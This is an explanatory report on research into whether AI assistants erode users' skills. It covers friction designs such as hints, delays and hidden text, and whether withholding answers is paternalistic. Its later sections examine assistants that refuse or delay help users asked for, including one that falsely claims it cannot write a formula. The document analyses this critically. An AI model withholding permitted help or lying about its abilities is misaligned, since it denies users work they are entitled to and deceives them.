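The percentages are relative to the scores of the textbook classes, so 17% lower does not mean 17 marks out of a hundred. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggested that pupils had used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". Pupils with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

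The trial cannot separate the effect of giving hints instead of answers from the effect of better information, because the researchers had also given the tutor version the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes. The plain chatbot had neither, and its answers were right only about half the time. Pupils who used the tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems, yet, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* stresses, they did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised alone, so the safeguards prevented a loss but did not produce a gain.

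The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial did not measure how long the harm lasts. A later experiment by André Barcaui, with 120 undergraduates, provides some evidence on this. Students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, against 68.5% for those who had studied without it.

Neither experiment concerned working adults. The closest test of that group is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for making a Python program do several things at once that none of them had used before. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks, and half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, a difference that chance would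 produce about one time in a hundred. That group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to work out the cause of each. This resembles the generation and testing effects that Bjork and others found in the laboratory, but here the difficulty was part of the job and nobody had added it.

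Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant, and sorted them into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
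| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The highest scores came from people who took the complete answer and then studied it, which fits the research on worked examples better than the idea that people must always try first. But only two people did this. Participants also weren't assigned to patterns, so the more curious or more able programmers may have asked better questions. The table is useful for suggesting experiments, but it is weak evidence for a rule about what an assistant should do.

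The experiment has other limits. Participants were told to work as fast as they could, for a flat fee, on a library they might never use again. The quiz did not test writing code. Anthropic, the AI company whose research programme supported the work, describes the participants as "mostly junior", although more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Goedecke, a software engineer, objected in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes its users "slower and dumber". That reading goes too far. The experiment shows that people using AI learned less about one library in about an hour, but it did not establish that AI made them slower.

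In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the adults who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so even after stricter warnings. The researchers could confirm compliance only by recording participants' screens on a different recruitment platform.

Some experiments, however, have found that people can learn from AI help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 participants in which those who worked through mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, against under 2% for those with no help. Their gains were statistically indistinguishable from those of people given help written by human tutors. Benjamin Lira and colleagues found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better letters unaided than those who had practised alone,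 despite having put in less effort. Cash and colleagues call this kind of evidence preliminary. They think people may learn by imitating good examples, such as a finished letter, whereas the bare answer to a sum teaches very little.

### Giving up sooner

A person might also keep a skill but become less willing to use it. Grace Liu and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,222 American adults, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, people solved 15 fraction problems, and some had an assistant for the first 12. The assistant already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed it without warning. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. There was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong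 answer, so the researchers took skipping as a sign that people had given up.

That experiment had a flaw, which the researchers point out. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the assistant could help a weak participant reach three. They removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, so the AI group probably contained more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment they tested everyone before the assistant appeared and used those results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the other group a sidebar with some worked solutions, so that both groups lost some help at the same moment. The difference shrank, with people who had had the assistant solving 71% of problems, against 77% for the other group. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was small enough to be due to chance.

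The third experiment used reading comprehension. People who had answered five questions with an assistant got 76% of the next three right and skipped 8%, while the other group got 89% right and skipped 1%. This time both differences were statistically significant. Together, the experiments provide stronger evidence for a drop in unaided performance than for a drop in persistence.

Results here also varied with how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had an assistant. The groups had performed similarly on a test beforehand, so ability is less likely to explain the gap. But people who chose to ask for answers may have cared less about the task to begin with, and the earlier test, which had only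 three easy problems, might not have revealed that.

Liu and colleagues propose two mechanisms. Once people are used to getting an answer in seconds, working for a minute may feel long. And people who never struggle through a problem may not find out what they can do, leaving them with the self-doubt that Risko and Gilbert associate with offloading. The experiments did not test either mechanism. Practice could also explain some of the result, because people without AI had just done 12 fraction problems, or 11 in the second experiment. Adults could not have forgotten how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes, so the experiments measured something closer to a temporary reluctance than to the loss of a skill. The researchers tested people immediately after taking the assistant away, and they say they do not know whether the effect lasts hours or days, or whether it accumulates with daily use.

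### People who already have the skill

Showing deskilling in the strict sense requires evidence about experienced people, and the most widely cited study concerns doctors. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In late 2021, four Polish clinics installed software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and from then on they used it or not depending on the date of the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the software before and after it arrived. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors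 had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study is observational and has no comparison clinic that never installed the software, so another change around the same time might be responsible. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking.

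With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with the 28.4% they had managed alone a few months earlier. Trials elsewhere have found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors' own ability had fallen, and that some of the gain in earlier trials came from the same decline in the comparison examinations. The patients who came after New Year may also have differed in some way the statistics did not capture. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and its researchers ask for prospective trials. They also note that detection fell most at the clinics where it had been highest, as one would expect if those earlier rates had been unusually high by luck.

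If the decline is real, it may be a loss of vigilance rather than knowledge. The researchers guess that doctors with constant access to the software become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. This fits the short time span better than the idea that people forget in three months what they have practised for decades. Vigilance might come back quickly once the software has gone, although nobody has tested this in these doctors.

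Other evidence on colonoscopy is more reassuring. Commentators on a study by Okumura and colleagues interpreted its results as "long-term learning and not deskilling", in the words of their title. The study took place at a single centre that ran detection software in half of its rooms from 2021 to 2023. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that access to such software raised detection among doctors of every skill level, across more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals. This is good for patients, but the study measured doctor and software together, so it cannot settle whether doctors got worse at working alone. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm deskilling and that "there is no established solution" to it yet.

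Aviation has dealt with skill loss from automation for longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation they normally relied on. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the plane by hand fairly well. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks of flying, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who reported letting their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse. The study is small and has no measurements from before the pilots began using automation, but it covers the effects of years of use, which no experiment on chatbots does. It also suggests that following along mentally while a tool does the work may protect part of a skill.

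### Months and years of use

There is almost no direct evidence on adults who use a general-purpose assistant day after day. The experiments by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues lasted between 15 minutes and a little over an hour. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 54 people write essays over four months, with or without ChatGPT, but each person did only three sessions, and 18 came back for a fourth in which the conditions were swapped. In 2016 Risko told Technology Networks that there was little research on the long-term consequences of offloading. Ten years later, Cash and colleagues, including Risko, still think it is too soon to know how handing mental work to AI will change people in the long run.

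Pooling the studies on education is of limited help because the experiments often do not make clear whether students could still use ChatGPT in the final test. If they could, their scores measured performance with a tool. In 2025 Ruiqi Deng and colleagues combined dozens of experiments and found that students who used ChatGPT scored considerably higher on average and reported less mental effort. This does not necessarily contradict the Turkish trial, where the plain chatbot also raised scores as long as pupils had it.

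A 2026 meta-analysis of university studies, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found that the effect of generative AI on learning outcomes did not differ significantly by subject, type of task, model version or length of the study. This doesn't show that duration is unimportant over a working life, because experiments in education seldom run longer than a course.

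Short experiments could exaggerate the danger if people merely resent losing a tool, since that effect will fade, or understate it if each delegated task makes the next more likely, since the effect will then grow. People may also learn to use assistants better, for instance by asking for explanations when they want to learn. The best-supported view for now is that people who hand over a whole task learn less about it than people who do it themselves, though the difference can shrink or disappear when they engage with the answer. Nobody yet knows how fast experienced adults lose a skill this way or how easily they recover it.

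### Which losses matter

Whether a loss of skill matters to a person depends mainly on what they will need the skill for, so even a proven loss is not always a reason for concern. The shop owner who gets a formula from an assistant does not learn the function, but they will never use it again.

Offloading a skill is most clearly a problem when the person will later have to work without the tool. A trainee accountant who will sit an exam without AI, for example, needs practice writing formulas because the exam tests that. The harm also depends on how suddenly the tool becomes unavailable and how long relearning takes. A bookkeeper whose assistant is down for a morning can look up a function and will probably remember it after a few minutes, but a pilot whose instruments fail doesn't have that time. The case for deliberate practice is therefore strongest for skills that people need rarely but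 immediately, and most requests to chatbots don't involve such skills.

A skill can also matter while the tool is working, because somebody has to check the output. Suppose the assistant gives the bookkeeper a lookup formula that finds only the first of two part-payments, so that a customer who has paid in full still seems to owe money. To notice this, the bookkeeper has to know that customers sometimes pay in two parts and test the formula on one who did. They don't need to remember the order of the arguments in `SUMIFS`. A habit of testing formulas on difficult cases would therefore do more to protect their ability to check the output than having to write every formula by hand.

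The skills of doing a task and checking it may be harder to separate in other work. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had to write and repair their own code were also better at finding errors in code someone else had written, which suggests that people learn to check partly by doing. More reliable assistants would leave a person with fewer mistakes to catch but also less practice in catching them. Where a missed mistake could harm someone else, such as a patient, keeping the skill matters for that person's sake as well as the user's.

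Finally, a person may care about being able to do something even if a tool can do it for them. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment comparing learning from web searches with learning from AI summaries. People who had used AI felt less ownership of what they had learned, and they then wrote shorter, less distinctive advice to a friend. For someone who likes to write, that would be a loss even if the assistant never made a mistake and never went offline. A test of unaided performance cannot reveal this kind of loss, because two bookkeepers might forget the same formula at the same rate, and one might miss being good with spreadsheets while the other was glad to stop using them.

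## Forms of friction in AI assistants and their measured effects

Researchers have tested many kinds of friction in AI assistants but have seldom measured the same outcome. Most trials measure whether people catch the AI's mistakes, which affects the quality of their current work. Others ask whether the finished work feels like the person's own. Only a few test what people can do without the assistant afterward, which is what matters to a trainee accountant before an exam. A design can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another.

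### Catching the AI's mistakes

People often accept a computer's advice when it is wrong, even if they would have got the answer right alone. Explaining the advice does not reliably help, because many people treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent and don't check its content. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried *cognitive forcing functions*, a remedy from medicine. These are steps at the moment of decision that interrupt a quick judgment and make the person reason it through, such as the checklists and diagnostic time-outs doctors use.

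The researchers showed 199 American adults photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI, designed to be wrong on a quarter of the questions, suggested replacements and gave reasons. Some people saw the suggestion at once, and some had no AI. The forcing designs made others click a button to see the suggestion, commit to their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

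| Arrangement | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it across all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion visible at once | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing design | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who saw the suggestion at once, though people with no AI did far better than either group. Across all questions, forcing made no difference. This implies that people did slightly worse with forcing when the suggestion was right, which roughly cancelled the gain when it was wrong. The results did not differ significantly between the designs that made people click, commit or wait.

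So the value of this friction depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. If an assistant is wrong once in a hundred answers, a 30-second wait slows all hundred to improve the odds of catching the one mistake. That may be worthwhile for a drug dose but probably isn't for a recipe.

Later trials have had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied the step-by-step plans that assistants now often write before starting a longer job. In the experiment, 214 adults reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered "what if" questions about changing one of its steps, some did both and some did neither.

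Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions worked best at reducing overreliance. However, people who answered them accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts only in comparison with the "what if" group, and the difference from people who had no questions could be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of a correct judgment (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were less than half as high with the assumptions questions as with none. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted the most flawed drafts. The trial is therefore poor evidence for either kind of question.

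*Investigating Interaction Friction in Generative AI* (Malaguti, Karran and colleagues, 2025) found that adding a summary or a form to a chatbot made no significant difference to how useful people thought the chatbot was, how mentally demanding they found the work or how well they did it. In a 2026 study by Jiayin Zhi and colleagues, people who started a task alone before getting an AI model's help could do better at critical thinking, provided they had enough time.

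A 2024 study by Federico Cabitza and colleagues tested friction on medical professionals. Ten spine specialists and six doctors in training each looked for fractures in 18 X-rays and recorded a diagnosis. The software then showed them three past X-rays with known diagnoses, two that matched the doctor's view and one that did not, without giving its own verdict. The doctor could then reconsider. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, 11 of them for the better.

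With this design, the doctor makes a full diagnosis every time, an advantage that accuracy figures don't measure. This might protect against the kind of decline that Budzyń and colleagues suspected in the Polish colonoscopy clinics, but a single session with 18 X-rays could not show whether it does.

### Six versions of a chatbot

Chen and Gero were more interested in whether people stayed involved in their own writing than in whether they caught errors. They built six versions of a chatbot, two for each of the three mechanisms in their classification.

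Two versions required users to contribute. One accepted only prompts of at least 20 words and kept its reply to about half the length of the prompt. The other made users write a tentative answer, then gave feedback and built on it. Two versions restricted access to the reply. One blurred the text unless the user held down the keys 1, 2, 9 and 0 together, which takes both hands and makes copying impractical. The other revealed the text for 15 seconds each time the user moved a slider. The remaining two changed the form of the reply, one using single sentences and the other only questions.

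Twenty-four people each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power and universal basic income. They wrote one with each version, one with a plain chatbot and one with no AI, in varying order. After each paragraph they rated their workload and how strongly they felt the writing was their own. They then had an interview and did 50 easy sums, to clear their short-term memory, before writing down as much of each paragraph as they could remember. A recall score of 1 means they remembered the whole paragraph.

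| Version | Minutes per paragraph | Workload above plain chatbot | Ownership (1–5) | Recall (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 3.2 | – | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| Long prompt, reply half its length | 6.6 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 0.61 |
| Own answer first | 5.2–5.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| Four keys held down to read | 5.2–5.4 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 0.61 |
| Text visible for 15 seconds | 5.2–5.4 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| One sentence per reply | 5.2–5.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 0.59 |
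| Questions only | 6.1 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 0.78 |
| No AI | 4.5 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 0.88 |

Chen and Gero report most of these results as differences from the plain chatbot. For those, the figure in the table is the plain chatbot's average plus the difference. Four of the versions took almost the same time, so the table gives one range for all four.

All six versions increased workload, time and the sense of ownership compared with the plain chatbot. But they took longer, on average, than writing the 60-word paragraph without AI, which also gave the highest sense of ownership and the best recall. Only the version that asked for the user's own answer first felt less demanding than writing alone.

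Chen and Gero do not report a statistical test of the difference in time between writing with friction and writing alone. Each person also used each version only once, so they probably spent some of the extra time getting used to unusual controls. The researchers did not grade the paragraphs, so the slower ones may have been better argued. Friction might also help more with a longer or harder task, where a person working alone could get stuck. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to help users by slowing an assistant down, because people can always do the work without it.

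#### Ownership and memory

Ownership scores partly reflect how much of the text came from the chatbot. When Chen and Gero asked people what ownership meant to them, 17 of the 24 said it grew with the human share of the work. The version that only asked questions supplied no prose to copy and produced the strongest sense of ownership of any version with friction. Hiding the text also raised ownership somewhat, but for one participant this was because the chatbot's help had become too awkward to use: "I just wrote it myself."

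The recall results need similar caution. People remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted in, as research on generation would predict. But remembering a paragraph half an hour later doesn't show that someone could write a better one next month, which the study did not test.

The version that made people write their own answer first is closest to an assistant that asks the user to try. It was also the only one whose recall scores were not significantly better than the plain chatbot's. People often gave a real opinion when asked, then let the chatbot turn it into finished prose. Chen and Gero suggest that contributing once at the start may not be enough if the user can accept what follows without thinking about it. The small sample may also have hidden a modest benefit.

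Recognition differed less between the versions. People had to pick their own sentence out of four, one of which was a paraphrase. They chose correctly 63% of the time for paragraphs written with the plain chatbot. Only the single-sentence and questions-only versions, in which the user had to put the paragraph together, raised that figure significantly, to well over 90%.

#### Frustration and workarounds

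The same version could help one person and annoy another. One participant found the questions-only chatbot helpful because its questions suggested what to think about. Another had already decided what to argue and wanted supporting facts, which the chatbot would not provide. The long-prompt version caused the most frustration. One participant described having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words" and thought it was not worth it.

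Some participants soon found ways round the minimum length. One added long strings of repeated letters to ordinary requests, and another pasted in text the chatbot had written earlier. Chen and Gero had included a check for repeated sentences to prevent padding, but these tricks still increased the word count without any extra thought. The same problem arises when pupils click through a tutor's hints to reach the last one.

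Other adaptations involved real work. People sent an average of six messages per paragraph with the single-sentence version and two with the plain chatbot. One participant asked in turn for a thesis, a first claim, an explanation, evidence and examples, planning the paragraph step by step, which is a large part of learning to write one. With the versions that hid the text, people asked for shorter replies that they could remember. This helped them cope with the interface, but they probably learned little about the topic from it.

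### Feedback on how people use AI

An assistant can also try to keep people practising without limiting the help it provides. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports an experiment by Sebastian Maier, Kai Schwabe and colleagues in Munich that left every answer available but tried to influence how often people asked for one. In August 2026, 704 adults in the United Kingdom practised ten fraction problems, seeing the correct solution after each, and then took a test without AI on six problems that used the same operations with new numbers.

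The assistant offered guidance by default and gave the complete answer only when someone explicitly asked for it. The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One had no assistant, one had only the assistant, and a third had the assistant and received a short AI-written message after each problem. The message described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice next time, but did not tell them to ask for less help.

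People in the reward group earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value. The last group had both the feedback and the reward.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
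| No assistant | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and reward | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and reward | 10% | 64% |

The researchers measured the effect of feedback by comparing the two groups that received it with the two groups whose assistant didn't provide it. They report the results as *odds ratios*, where 1 means no difference between groups and 2 means the odds of an outcome are twice as high.

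| Comparison | Odds ratio for asking for the complete answer (95% interval) | Odds ratio for a correct test answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback against no feedback | 0.47 (0.22–1.00) | 1.51 (0.98–2.33) |
| Reward against no reward | 0.66 (0.31–1.40) | 0.76 (0.50–1.18) |

With feedback, a person's odds of asking for the complete answer on a given problem were about half as high, and their odds of answering a test question correctly were about 50% higher. These ratios describe the change for an individual, so they look larger than the differences between group averages. Average test scores work out to about 66% with feedback and 60% without.

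The evidence for both effects of feedback is weak. The 95% interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, reaches 1 (no effect) for requests for answers and includes 1 for test scores. The researchers called both results significant because they used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. They registered this choice before collecting data, so they did not pick the test to suit the result, but both results would have narrowly missed the conventional threshold for significance with the more usual two-sided test. Part of the difference in test scores also arose because the group with the reward alone did poorly.

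The feedback also had little harm to prevent. People who had only the assistant scored three percentage points lower on the test than people with no assistant, a difference that chance could easily explain. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly for an answer was itself a small friction that protected people's practice. Fewer than 40% of those with only the assistant ever asked for a complete answer, whereas most people in the second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* mainly wanted answers.

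This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot test it because every group with an assistant had the same rule. The experiments also differed in that Maier and colleagues told people beforehand that they would take the test without AI, whereas in Liu and colleagues' first experiment the assistant disappeared without warning. People who expect a test have a reason to practise, but few people expect one when they ask a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula.

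People who received feedback did no better than people who had practised alone, and neither did students who used the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial. Maier and colleagues tested people immediately after about ten minutes of work on fractions, so it is unknown whether even the modest benefit lasts.

The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a habit of asking for complete answers. Similar shares of people with and without feedback asked for at least one complete answer. After asking for one, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. Those who got feedback did not become noticeably better at predicting their own scores, so it is less clear that they understood their abilities better.

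The reward instead led people to use the assistant less for everything, even though asking for guidance lost them no points. They reported more mental effort than people who had the feedback, but their test scores were no better. The reward seems to have put people off useful help as well as answers.

Across all the groups with an assistant, people who asked for complete answers more often did worse on the test. Each ten-percentage-point increase in such requests was associated with 32% lower odds of a correct test answer. But people chose how often to ask, and those who were worse at fractions had more reason to, so prior ability may explain part of the link, as the researchers acknowledge.

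Maier and colleagues think that general-purpose assistants could give this kind of feedback by default, since it withholds nothing. In their sample message, the assistant tells a user that this is the fifth integration problem it has solved that week, and that the user will have less practice for "the exam". That message works only because the assistant has information about the exam. They accept that a complete answer is better for someone drafting an email, filling in a tax return or sorting data.

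### Who benefits from friction

Friction may most help people who already enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called *need for cognition*. Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait and found that, when the AI was wrong, forcing designs raised the share of fully correct meal replacements from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that high scorers benefited more. However, both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier question of which ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the gap may appear only when a task is hard.

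In the fraction experiment, people who disliked effortful thinking or doubted their ability asked for complete answers more often and did worse on the test. Feedback did not work noticeably better for some people than for others. Maier and colleagues cite earlier research in which withholding answers demotivated weaker students and made them depend more on the system. If that finding holds more widely, refusing to give answers would do the most harm to people who are already struggling, while a message about their habits would still let them get the help they need.

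Willingness to accept friction also varies. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers using AI to come up with ideas, describes one who pasted in the AI's text word for word when there was no friction. Friction is meant to prevent this, but the same designer rejected it outright. The study also discusses fatigue with friction and who bears the burden of it. It recommends explaining what the friction is for and letting people opt out, since unavoidable friction drives them away. The study acknowledges that an easy way out may defeat the purpose. The people who opt out first may well be those who paste the most.

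When asked to design their own writing assistant, many of Chen and Gero's participants similarly described one that could switch between asking questions and giving direct help. One participant thought questions were good for studying but should be optional when writing. The learning modes in some chatbots already work roughly like this.

### Which kinds of friction give useful practice

An interface's design affects every condition for a desirable difficulty except whether the person will later need the skill. Above all, it affects whether they practice the skill itself and have a correct answer to compare with their attempt.

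| Kind of friction | What the user practises | Correct answer afterwards? | Main result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | The task itself | Yes, if the assistant supplies one | More ownership, but no significant gain in recall |
| Questions only | The task itself | No | Best recall of the six chatbot versions, but slow |
| One sentence at a time | Planning and assembling the answer | In pieces | Better recall and recognition |
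| Minimum prompt length | Describing the task | Partly | Better recall, but the longest time and most frustration |
| Delay or hidden text | Nothing, unless the user thinks meanwhile | Yes | More errors caught in one trial, frustration in another |
| Questions about the AI's plan | Checking | Depends on the design | Contradictory results on accuracy |
| Feedback on AI use | Nothing directly, but it may lead to more practice | Yes | Fewer requests for answers, and perhaps better test scores |

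Asking users to try first meets the conditions best, provided they then compare their attempt with the correct answer. Chen and Gero's results suggest that people may skip this step when the assistant then gives them a polished version ready to paste. The assistant they tested gave feedback before adding its own ideas, but even this did not reliably help people remember what they had written. An assistant could draw more attention to the comparison, for instance by showing exactly where the attempt and the correct answer differ.

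An assistant that only asks questions makes people do the work, but it may leave them with a wrong answer. It suits someone who has the knowledge and needs help organising it. For a beginner who has never seen the function that adds up matching rows, questions about it are likely to cause the unproductive kind of struggle that both sides of the worked-examples debate reject.

Minimum prompt lengths may lead users to practice the wrong skill. Someone who describes an invoice spreadsheet in 20 words practices explaining a problem, which is useful for working with an assistant but does little to teach them to write the formula. The two skills overlap more in writing tasks, because a long prompt can contain most of the argument.

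Delays and hidden text mostly just obstruct. People can use the time to think, as Buçinca and colleagues hoped, or look at another tab. Their trial could not show which happened, because it did not compare a plain wait with one that people had to fill with work. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) compares AI access that users unlock by engaging with the task against a delay of similar length that ends regardless of what they do. A timer would be enough if the two had the same effect. If only engagement helped, there would be little reason to use a bare delay for learning.

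Checking an AI's work is also a skill, and it is worth practising whenever a person will remain responsible for that work. Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues built tools for programming education in which learners put scrambled lines of correct code back in order, predict a variable's value before the program continues, or find errors deliberately added to the code. Each exercise starts from a complete solution, so beginners always have something to work from. The exercises suit classrooms better than offices, where few people would want an assistant to add deliberate errors to their work.

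If the bookkeeper tried first, the assistant could point out how the attempt differed from the correct formula. For example, if the attempt were a lookup that found only the first of two part-payments, the comparison would show why `SUMIFS` is needed. The bookkeeper would have practised both writing the formula and spotting a mistake in it.

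## Paternalism and the user's choice of what to delegate

If a bookkeeper asks for a formula and the assistant asks them to try first, they may keep a useful skill. But they don't get what they asked for, because someone else has decided that practice would do them more good. Philosophers call this sort of treatment *paternalism*. Most of them think paternalism counts against an act, though other reasons can outweigh it. They disagree about what makes an act paternalistic, and some definitions don't cover an assistant that withholds an answer.

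### Dworkin's conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a widely used definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another when:

- what they do, or fail to do, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
- they do it without that person's consent;
- they do it only because they believe it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

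Unrequested friction always meets the no-consent condition for paternalism, since by definition the user has not agreed to it. This is true even if the user doesn't object or notice, as when someone receives a hint without realising that the assistant could have written the whole formula.

Motives are harder to check, because people often have several reasons for the same act. Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, gives the example of a student, Martha, who refuses to help Mary with a maths problem because she thinks Mary will learn more by solving it herself. Refusing also saves Martha some trouble. Hausman mentions that one possible test is to ask whether Martha would still have refused if it had saved her nothing. Similarly, a company might cap the help it gives free users and say that the cap protects their skills. If it would lift the cap as soon as computing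 became cheaper, its real reason was to save money.

Forms of friction differ mainly in how much they interfere. Dworkin counts imposing requirements or conditions as a clear case of interference, along with lying and withholding information a person has a right to.

| Friction | Effect on the user's choice | Does it interfere? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation added to the answer | None, since the user can skip it | No |
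| Feedback on AI use | None, since every answer stays available | No, unless it misleads or nags |
| Offer of a choice | The user has to answer a question | Barely |
| Delay, hidden text or one sentence at a time | The user gets the answer later or with more trouble | Yes, mildly |
| Own answer first, or questions about the AI's plan | The user has to work before getting the result | Yes, if the user cannot decline |
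| Minimum prompt length | The user has to write more than the task needs | Yes |
| Hints or questions only | The user cannot get the finished answer | Yes, if the user has a claim to it |
| Refusal | The user gets nothing | Yes, if the user has a claim to help |

An assistant that asks "Would you like to try it first?" is being courteous if it gives the formula when the user replies "no, just the formula." If it responds with another question, it has made trying first a condition of getting help.

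An assistant that claims it cannot write a formula, when it can, is lying to the user as well as creating friction. Dworkin thinks that even a well-meant lie is wrong unless something outweighs it, because it takes away part of a person's ability to decide how to reach their own ends. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), a study of styles of AI advice, recommends "legible" friction, where users understand why the assistant is asking them to pause and can see how to go on. This at least lets people decide whether to put up with it.

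### Whether withholding help interferes with anything

A developer could object that the last two rows of the table do not describe interference, because users are as free to write the formula as they were before the assistant existed and can always open another chatbot. Dworkin finds such cases difficult. He imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money and leaves that child's inheritance to another child, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. It is hard to say what freedom the father has taken away, because the first child had no legal claim to the money. Similarly, someone using a free chatbot has no obvious claim to a formula.

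The objection is weaker when people have a claim to help. Someone who pays for a general-purpose assistant has bought help with whatever they bring to it, and an employee whose firm allows only one AI tool cannot switch to another. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin also rejects the objection itself, because she argues that paternalism need not restrict anyone's freedom. On her account, published in 2000, A treats B paternalistically when A substitutes A's own judgement or agency for B's, in a matter that is legitimately B's to control, because A thinks A's judgement is in some respect better. Hausman adapted Martha's refusal from one of Shiffrin's examples, and he agrees that it is paternalistic even though Mary can ask anyone else. His own simpler definition, which he frames for governments, is also based on substituted judgement. It covers politicians who would cut unemployment benefit because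 they think generous benefits harm the unemployed by discouraging work, even though they would only be withdrawing help.

Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, describes a woman called Fatima who loves loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warnings that she may lose her hearing. Her friend Rob hides her car keys so that she misses one, which interferes with something that belongs to her. If he had instead refused to drive her there for the same reason, he would have taken nothing of hers, and it is doubtful that his refusal would be paternalistic on Dworkin's definition. It clearly would be on Shiffrin's, because he would have substituted his judgment for Fatima's about whether she should go. An assistant that withholds a formula is like the friend who refuses to drive, unless the user has paid for its help and so has a claim to it.

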